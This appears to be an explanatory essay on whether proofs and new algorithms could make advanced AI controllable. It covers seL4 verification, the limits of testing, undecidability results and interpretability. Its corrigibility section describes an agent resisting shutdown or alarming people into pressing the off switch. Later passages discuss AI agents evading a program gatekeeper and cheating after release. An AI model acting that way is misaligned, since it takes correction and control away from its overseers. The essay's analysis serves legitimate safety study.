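# Whether new mathematics and algorithms could make advanced AI controllable

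## Neural networks, proofs and the meanings of control

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. A procedure called training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a body of data. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, put the number of weights in a modern generative model at between a billion and a trillion. The engineers who trained such a model can look at every weight, but they cannot tell from the weights what the model will do in a situation they have not tried, or prove that it will never do some particular thing.

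Some researchers think new mathematics and algorithms could change this. Whether they are right depends partly on what a proof offers that a test does not, and partly on what people mean by "control", which has at least three meanings in this field.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the constants as well as the weights, and "weights" here includes both.

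Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU units in the middle, and an output unit that only adds:

- a = ReLU(2x − 1)
- b = ReLU(1 − x)
- output = 1·a + 3·b

For x = 2, a is 3, b is 0 (because 1 − 2 is negative), and the output is 3.

Suppose the training data contain an example in which the input 2 should give 5. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and a simple choice is the squared error, (3 − 5)² = 4. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

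new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss)

The rate of change for the weight that multiplies a in the output is 2 × (3 − 5) × 3 = −12. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises from 1 to 1.12. By the same rule, the 2 inside the first unit becomes 2.08 and the −1 becomes −0.96. The second unit's weights don't change, because that unit was switched off for this input. The output for x = 2 is now about 3.58, and the loss has fallen from 4 to about 2.0.

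Training a language model means repeating this step on many batches of text, with a loss that measures how badly the model predicted the next word or word fragment. Later stages use example answers, and then a numerical reward for good answers. Nobody at any stage writes down a rule for the model's behaviour that a second person could check.

### Testing on samples and proving for all inputs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. One example for the little network, before its training step, is that every input from 0 to 3 must give an output of at least 1.

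One can check the specification by sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs, or by proof. The two ReLU units switch on or off at x = 0.5 and x = 1, so the output is made up of straight segments that meet at those points. Each segment is lowest at one of its ends, so it is enough to calculate the output at 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, which gives 3, 1.5, 1 and 5. These four calculations prove that the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

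Now add three more units to the middle layer, so that the output also includes

−10,000·ReLU(x − 2) + 20,000·ReLU(x − 2.0005) − 10,000·ReLU(x − 2.001).

These cancel out everywhere except in a narrow range just above x = 2, where the output drops to about −2. The network now breaks its specification on roughly 1 input in 5,000, so a thousand random tests have an 82% chance of missing the fault. The proof method finds it at once because it checks every point where a unit switches, and 2.0005 is one of them.

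Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Engineers have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, this way. Specialized algorithms can also verify some neural networks, though only ones far smaller than a language model.

A proof covers only what its specification covers. This is a serious restriction for a system that acts in the world, because whether it causes harm depends on more than the network's outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore also ask for a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The proof then holds relative to that model and may be worth little if the model is wrong.

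### Why a clean test record proves so little about rare failures

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1 in 100 million and a developer runs a million tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000, or about 99%. A perfectly safe system would also pass every test, so this result barely helps the developer distinguish the two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, the system in this example would fail about ten times daily.

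If a system passes N tests without a failure, we can put a ceiling of about 3/N on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three (*SignalCount* (2026) derives the 90% version, 2.3/N). After a million clean tests, the ceiling is 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car that failed exactly that often would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

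All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, and often they don't. OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and most forecasts of misbehaviour rates came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But the forecast for one kind of cheating was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live one, which more samples would not have fixed.

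Evaluators of AI agents, systems that choose their outputs to bring about some outcome, often split a dangerous task into milestones and test each separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts an agent could be certified for after ten failed attempts at each of four milestones, if the chance that it ever completes the task must be at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more successful in deployment than in the test, which the test cannot check.

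Sampling can be used to forecast risk across many more queries than were tested. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query is to draw out a bad answer, even when none appears, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. This method improves on counting failures, but it still extrapolates across two orders of magnitude and needs test queries drawn from the same source as the real ones.

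Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a larger sample of tests would not solve the problem. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. Nobody should trust it on the 121st, because nothing connects one entry to the next. People trust a pocket calculator because there is a short theory of how it works, and the tests support that theory. Worden holds that a large network is like the table, because any theory of it would be a list of billions of weights, too complex to reason with. This argument does not hold for networks in general, since the proof about the small network used only its list of weights. His claim therefore has to rest on size, and it is an open question whether a similar proof is possible for a network with a billion weights.

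### Three things "controllable" can mean

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if someone can steer it to a chosen state. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models. For a given opening of a conversation, the reachable set is everything a user could get the model to produce with some sequence of prompts. The model is controllable over a range of outputs if the whole range is reachable from every opening. The researchers asked three small models for stories of a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corrected them over five turns. None of the models was fully controllable this way, but two became so when the first prompt included five worked examples.

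The *Controllable AI* article, from November 2026, builds a wider programme on this idea. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat a generative model as several nested processes, from the mixing of words within a layer up to the exchange with a user, and propose a feedback controller for each. One controller uses a linear formula to estimate a feature, such as negativity, from the numbers inside a layer. If the estimate leaves an allowed range, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it back. This keeps the estimate in range, but whether the behaviour follows depends on how well the formula, which is itself fitted to data, tracks that behaviour. The two researchers say that theirs is not a finished theory.

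Steerability is also an odd goal on its own, since users could steer a fully steerable model toward harmful outcomes. The certificates in this work come from sampling, and the method of Cheng and colleagues excludes outcomes below a probability that the tester picks. Under their formula, a tester needs about 3.7 million runs from a single opening to be 95% sure of catching an unsafe outcome that has a one-in-a-million probability.

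A second meaning of control is that the system is guaranteed never to cross certain limits, or to cross them only with a probability below some proven bound, even if nobody can steer it. Dalrymple and colleagues have this meaning in mind, and it is the one that specifications and proofs fit most naturally.

The third is that people can correct the system after deployment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use roughly this definition in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), where a controllable system shows its state to an outside controller and carries out the controller's instructions. This is a routine engineering requirement for ordinary software, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) why it may be harder to meet for a capable agent. An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched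 on, so it has a reason to resist the off switch. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite such incentives.

One fix is to reward the agent for shutting down when told to. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its task. If the reward for shutdown is 0, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if the reward is 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by alarming them. A reward of exactly 10 points removes both incentives in this toy case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements, including that any new agents the system builds must also be correctable.

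Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, made progress by replacing the single score with five, ranked so that deferring to people always outweighs doing the task. He proves that an agent maximising these scores waits for human approval, and that small errors in the learned scores lead only to a small chance of failure. The proof assumes that the agent maximises the scores, or nearly does. Training a network to do so remains a task for ordinary machine learning, and much of the original worry was about that step. Another problem is whom the agent should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent from a merely submissive one, which would follow a malicious order, and describes building agents that defer to legitimate authority but still refuse misuse as an unsolved problem.

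A system can have one of these properties without another, such as proven limits but no off switch. Nayebi also shows that an agent can meet the conditions for correctability and still do more harm than good on average, for instance if the people overseeing it approve the wrong things.

### Three routes

Researchers have taken three routes towards one or more of these properties. The most direct is to explain existing networks or prove things about them. Another is to train networks in a different form to make them easier to read or safer by design. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose something similar, calling for architectures built for control from the start. The most radical route is to replace the network with something people can read and verify. Worden goes part of the way by keeping the network but adding a guard that can block its outputs. He argues that the guard must be conventional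 software or symbolic AI (explicit rules and facts), since otherwise nobody could prove anything about the guard either.

The main cases differ in which kind of control they aim at:

- The seL4 kernel: staying within limits, for ordinary code written by hand.
- The theorems said to rule out control: mostly staying within limits, which some writers take them to make unprovable.
- Cyc and Stockfish, two systems with hand-written knowledge: none of the three directly, but they test whether the replacement route can match trained networks.
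- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the authors of *Corrigibility* worked: correctability, in an AI built on a more understandable basis.
- Networks for aircraft collision avoidance: staying within limits, by proof about the trained network.
- Language models built to be readable: steerability and correctability, by finding the part behind a behaviour and changing it.
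- The Alignment Research Center: staying within limits, by estimating from the weights how often a network would cross them.
- Scientist AI: staying within limits, using a predictor trained to have no goals of its own and so no reason to resist correction.
- Safeguarded AI: staying within limits, relative to a world model.
- Replacing the network with a verified program: staying within limits, by proof about the program.

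## The seL4 kernel and whether a network differs in kind from a program

seL4, an operating-system kernel, is the best evidence that people can prove things about a useful program of realistic size. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is small, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly, and it handles only basic jobs such as sharing out memory, passing messages between programs and deciding which program runs next.

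### Proving a kernel correct

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how it does it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code.

The seL4 scheduler decides which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, it picks any ready thread or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same using pointers and linked lists.

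The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, which means that the lower level never does anything the upper level forbids. The team first defined a relation R that pairs each state s of the lower level with matching states σ of the upper level. Then they proved this for every step:

if R(s, σ) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′, then the upper level can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

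If the two levels start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. Suppose threads 3 and 5 are ready and thread 3 has the higher priority. The C code picks thread 3, and the abstract specification allows 3, 5 or the idle thread, so the step matches. If a bug made the code pick thread 7, which is waiting for a message, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail at that point.

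Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. For example, the scheduler's lists only work if every forward link has a correct link back, so the team had to show that no kernel operation leaves a link broken. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort on the step between the abstract and executable specifications. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked it.

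The theorem holds for any program that runs on top of the kernel. Klein and colleagues modelled a user program as able to change the memory it has access to in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covers. That is roughly 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

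Students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to a second type of processor had already found 16 defects. The proof of the C code uncovered another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 255, but the code checked for zero.

### Attack teams against verified vehicles

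The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried out this kind of software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA hired a "red team" of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the documents and source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers took over the original quadcopter in flight and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the seL4 developers.

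Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that it ignores any command without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

For the second round, the engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and split the computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software. DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights on the Linux side from the start. The team destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not get out of the Linux partition or disrupt the quadcopter's flying.

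In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA put two test pilots on board during the final trial, which is some evidence of how far the agency trusted the software.

A red team's failure over six weeks is only a test result, with the usual weaknesses of testing. It counts for more here because a theorem already showed that the attackers' partition could not write to the other. Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof, but the design made that tolerable by limiting what each unproved part could access.

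### What the proof assumes

The seL4 developers publish a list in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are:

- **Hardware:** the processor works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Start-up code:** some 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
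- **Other devices:** no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- **Compiler:** the 2009 proof trusted the program that turns C into machine code. On some processors an automatic tool now verifies its output, so the assumption has gone.
- **Leaks:** a later proof that secrets do not escape covers only the channels in the model, and an attacker may still learn something from how long operations take.

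The proof also relies on the specification being what people want. The abstract specification alone allows a scheduler that always picks the idle thread, so that no program ever runs. The executable specification excludes this only because somebody thought to write down a priority rule.

Errors do occur in the parts that a proof assumes are correct. The seL4 developers report no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use, but small ones in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues report that random testing in 2011 of CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, found bugs in its unverified front end and its hardware model, but none in the proved part.

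### What carries over to a network

Like a kernel, a trained network is deterministic. With the same weights, input and random numbers, it produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A proof can treat the random numbers, which Worden counts as an obstacle, as one more input and cover every value, just as the seL4 proof covers every user program. No single method can settle every question about every program, but that limit also applies to kernels and did not prevent the seL4 proof.

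The seL4 theorem covers any program that runs on top of the kernel, including a neural network. An engineer could replace the camera software with a language model and be sure, given the theorem's assumptions, that the model would never overwrite the flight software. But a language model can also do harm through channels it is supposed to use, such as its answers to users. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method yields less when safety depends on the behaviour of a large component. Going further would require proofs about the network itself, and people disagree about whether those are possible.

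### Three positions on understanding a network

In response to the claim that AI is harmless or well understood because it is "just math", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that humans are "just biochemistry" in the same sense. They argue in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that knowing the rules for the smallest parts does not tell anyone what the whole will do. On another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare understanding an AI at that level to explaining the gears of a car in terms of quantum fields.

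Their standard for real understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because its engineers could have explained every number in it. They guess that research on the insides of networks has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way it needs to go. They admire one result from the research lab Transluce, which investigated why a language model rated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the parts of the network that responded most strongly were related to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that fixing such a fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

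This is a claim about present knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that "we don't have it yet", not that it is unattainable. The claim still looks right. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that auditing models for bad aims was "starting to get really hard" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Worden thinks neither future engineers nor a superintelligence could form a workable theory of a large network, because the only way to use its list of weights would be to run it. He adds that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output, so nobody could deduce anything about the network's behavior across a whole set of inputs.

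The point about small changes also applies to seL4. Changing one bit of a request can turn it into a different request, and the proof still holds. Many networks are less sensitive than that. In the small network of the previous section, before the extra units are added, the output never changes more than three times as fast as the input. The extra units raise that limit to about 10,000 times, which still bounds the change in output, but much more loosely.

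His multiplication table doesn't show what he wants either. Someone who can read the table can have a computer check every entry against the definition of multiplication, and that check is a proof, even though the table has no short theory. Checking a language model this way would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 fragments has about 4,700 digits. A useful proof has to cover many prompts at once, as the kernel's invariants cover many states, so the network must have some structure that the proof can use.

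Some networks do have such structure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks trained on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. The networks had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network can get the combined angle from the separate ones with a school formula:

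cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the weights and by removing parts of the calculation to see what happened. They also found that the networks first memorised examples, then gradually built up the circular method, and finally dropped the memorised answers. So a network of this kind starts out much like Worden's table and ends up much like a calculator. Its list of weights stays the same length throughout, so the length of the list cannot be what makes a theory impossible.

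Explaining how networks do modular addition was slow, though, even though a child can do the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes several years of competing explanations. Different training settings produced different mechanisms, and when some researchers extended the explanation to another kind of mathematical object, others found that networks used a different mechanism there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gave the first full account of how two-layer networks learn the task, from the start of training to the finished network. A language model has also memorised a great many facts, which probably have no short theory.

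Paul Christiano takes the opposite view to Worden. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), written when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he says that networks are "not qualitatively different from other computational systems", only more complex. He argues from the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a calculation, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of a table. He thinks the same is very likely true of networks.

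This is a reasonable bet, but the record may make it look better than it is. The surprises mathematicians have explained are mostly ones people came across and could state simply, whereas training searches through billions of weights for anything that works. ARC doesn't yet have a counterexample to offer Worden. It also can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, according to a reply in its name under the post. That standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues use.

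Christiano and Worden also mean different things by a theory. Worden wants one that a person can reason with. Christiano would accept a huge mathematical object that no human could read, as long as a computer could use it to predict what the network does. People trust the 3,500-page seL4 proof because a machine checked it, which gives Christiano's view some support, but they could at least read its top-level specification.

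### Origin

Much of the case for calling networks a new kind of thing is about how they are made. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", according to AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025).

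In practice, it matters a good deal whether code was written with a proof in mind. After reviewing eight verified systems, Fisher and colleagues concluded, "Don't verify existing code artefacts". Experts have to extract the properties they need from finished code, while programmers who know that a proof is coming can make choices that help. The seL4 team avoided some ordinary features of C, kept interrupts mostly switched off, and rearranged code when the proof got stuck.

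A network is close to the worst kind of finished code to verify, because it has no design documents, there is no programmer to ask, and another round of training can change every weight at once. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) kept the seL4 proof up to date through almost a decade of changes, but this took a lot of work. One new feature that amounted to less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of extra proof.

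Still, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the program or network it covers was made. The four calculations that settled the small network's specification would be just as valid if somebody had chosen the weights by hand. People have also verified code that nobody wrote with proof in mind. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* did this for a standard Java sorting routine. The work exposed a bug that extensive testing had missed and that only lists of at least 67 million items can trigger. The routine did, however, have the minimum structure and modularity that the researchers say they needed.

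So research could plausibly remove this difference, either by training networks in a form that is easier to prove things about or by recovering the structure after training, as Nanda and colleagues did.

### Size

seL4 took 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof for 7,500 lines. If each weight needed as much work as a line of C, a network with a trillion weights would take about 1.5 billion person-years. A weight isn't a line of code, so the figure means little, except that nobody will do this by hand. AI systems can now write many such proofs, including up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in a test by *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, but they too need something manageable to prove.

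The difficulty of verifying a program may depend less on its size than on its structure. The CompCert compiler took 3 person-years, code and proof together, against 13 for seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler works in a series of separate passes, so the proof splits into separate proofs, while the parts of a microkernel all depend on each other. A compiler's correctness is also easy to define, because the code it produces must behave like the source. A network has layers, but training does not give each layer a function that someone could state and prove separately.

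Whether research can remove this difference is the most uncertain of the three questions. Christiano hopes a computer can search for explanations much as training searches for weights, without needing much more computation. He puts the odds of this below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

### Specification

The abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months, a small part of the total effort. That was possible because a kernel has a limited set of operations and its designers knew what each was for. Even so, *KerSpecGen* calls writing specifications an industry-wide bottleneck for kernels. Nobody has anything close to a full specification for a language model. Giving good advice, for example, has no precise meaning the way sorting a list does.

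A commenter on Christiano's post raises this point against him, arguing that following an instruction to the letter may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. If so, even with a perfect explanation of the weights, we still wouldn't know which behaviour to forbid. ARC partly accepts this in its replies. For now it works on questions with exact definitions, and it describes its ideas for the harder ones as "far from a complete story".

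This difference would remain even if networks were small and fully understood, because it concerns what people want from them. A kernel would have the same problem if its users wanted it to make wise decisions. The commenter accepts that people can specify narrower requirements, such as never opening certain data or never taking an irreversible action without confirmation. Engineers could write these down today, and for some of them, seL4's approach of limiting what a component can reach would be enough, without any theory of the network.

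## Theorems said to rule out control

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Several writers have applied his result to AI and concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced system. The core proofs are short and correct, but people disagree about how much they imply for a particular AI, which its developers may have designed so that its safety could be proved.

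### From stopping to harm

Suppose a program called HALTS could always determine correctly whether any program P would eventually stop on any input i. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the code of a program P and uses HALTS to check whether P would stop when given its own code as input. D loops forever if HALTS outputs "it stops", and stops if HALTS outputs "it runs forever".

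When D is given its own code, it loops if HALTS predicts that it stops, and stops if HALTS predicts that it loops. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, get from here to safety in a few lines. Take any program P and input i, and build a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P on i, sealed off from the outside world.
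2. Do something harmful.

Q gets to step 2 only if P stops, so Q is harmful exactly when P stops on i. If a safety checker gave the right answer for every program, anyone could find out whether P stops on i by building Q and running the checker on it. This procedure would be HALTS, which cannot exist, so no such checker can exist either.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026, when he wrote the paper. Pérez-Acle ran the program past two million and the safe stayed shut, but no test, however long, could show that the program is safe, whereas a proof of the conjecture would.

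### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a password. Every such property is undecidable, which means no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, not the text of its code. A computer can easily check, for example, whether a program contains an instruction to open a safe. If there is no such instruction, and no other way to open the safe, the program can't open it. This check wrongly rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. The theorem allows that, because it only rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it answers yes or no.

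The theorem also assumes programs with no limit on time or memory. It rules out a single method for checking the safety of all such programs, but the safety of a particular program may still be provable.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues try to show that a superintelligence cannot be contained. By containment they mean a procedure that stops the machine from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. To apply a limit on checking programs in general to this one machine, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any such program. Checking this machine would then be as hard as checking every program. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs".

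The paper got a lot of press when a journal published it in 2021. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answers that engineers are not interested in arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption about simulation, since engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

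Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also argue, in their case for provably safe AI, that people should design systems so that a proof is possible. seL4 is an existing program built this way.

The argument has a further weakness, because people can prove some properties of a machine even if it can run arbitrary programs. A computer running seL4 can run any program, and the proof that one partition cannot write to another still holds. The construction by Alfonseca and colleagues makes a similar assumption, since step 1 runs an unknown program safely. The danger comes from step 2, where a harmful action depends on the result. The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses Turing's theorem and a related one by Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful models will be unpredictable. Even if they are, some facts about them may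 be easy to prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is in practice with tiny abstract computers that have only five internal states. About 40 of these seemed never to stop, but nobody had proved it. No general method can decide whether an abstract computer will stop, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a machine-checked proof.

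### A gatekeeper for programs written by an AI

CSER's proposal, an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, would greatly limit today's AI agents, which write and run code all the time. If they keep doing so, somebody has to decide which programs to allow. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper who can read each program and must back every verdict with a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

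If a program breaks a rule like "never open the safe", the certificate is the number of the step at which it does so, and anyone can check this by running the program that far. But no system of certificates covers every program that keeps the rule, because some of them are like Q with a P that never stops. For a rule like "every customer eventually gets an answer", even violations can be impossible to confirm, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

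Any correct set of rules also fails to certify a safe program that people can write down explicitly. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified the program, it would open the safe and the rules would be wrong. So correct rules never certify it, and it is safe because it never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple checkers, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

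A time limit removes the undecidability. Running a program for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, shows whether it opens the safe in that time. But no faster method always works. If a gatekeeper reaches its verdicts well before the hour is up, a program can compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, which makes the verdict wrong.

To measure how often this matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is only partly reassuring, since the main reason to have a gatekeeper is that the AI might be trying to get past it.

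The gatekeeper still has good options, because it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel works like this. It accepts the small extension programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. A crude list can exclude many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's smallest models, a list that excluded anything containing the forbidden action admitted 72% of the safe cases, and this fell to 47% as the models grew from three states to five. A better list would exclude fewer safe cases. The gatekeeper can also let the program run and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. This works for an action such as opening a safe, but not for harm that nobody recognises until later.

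Pérez-Acle's practical lesson for people who write rules is that "never leaks data" has no complete set of certificates, but "calls the audit program before writing anything" does, because a finite record of a program's actions can prove that it followed the second rule.

### A question that a trusted system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. The result depends heavily on how they define them:

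- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI):** if a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always gives an answer, even if it is only "don't know". Consider a program that asks A, "Does this program always stop?" The program loops forever if A says yes and stops otherwise. A safe system can't say yes, because that would make its answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that the program stops, but A can never say so. Since a human can solve a problem that A cannot, A is not an AGI by the definition above.

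The proof is sound, but its definitions are far from what most people mean by these words. "Safe" here concerns the truthfulness of answers, so a safe system could still help someone build a weapon. A system also does not count as an AGI if it fails a single puzzle constructed around its own answers. People fail that kind of test too. For example, Alice cannot truthfully answer "Will Alice answer no to this question?", although Bob can. Similarly, a second AI that trusted A could solve the puzzle about A. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. They say all three properties may be compatible under looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice.

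### Machines that always stop

Turing's argument depends on programs that might run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes building only AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network already meets this condition, since it does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all and check each output against a specification.

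Checking every possible state soon becomes infeasible as a system grows. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to around 2^80 possible states. A machine that checked a billion billion states a second could check them all in two weeks, but a system with that many states can store only 80 bits, or about ten characters of text.

Their more practical suggestion is to filter the network's outputs. A second program, the judge, checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock reply. This guarantees that the combined system meets the judge's criteria, however strange the network is. All the difficulty then lies in writing a judge that captures what people want, and Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already done this.

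Agents bring the original problem back, because a language model that repeatedly acts and looks at the result may never stop, even though each pass does. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They say clearly that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. An agent can also do a lot of damage before its counter runs out, or start another program that has no counter.

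### Systems that change themselves

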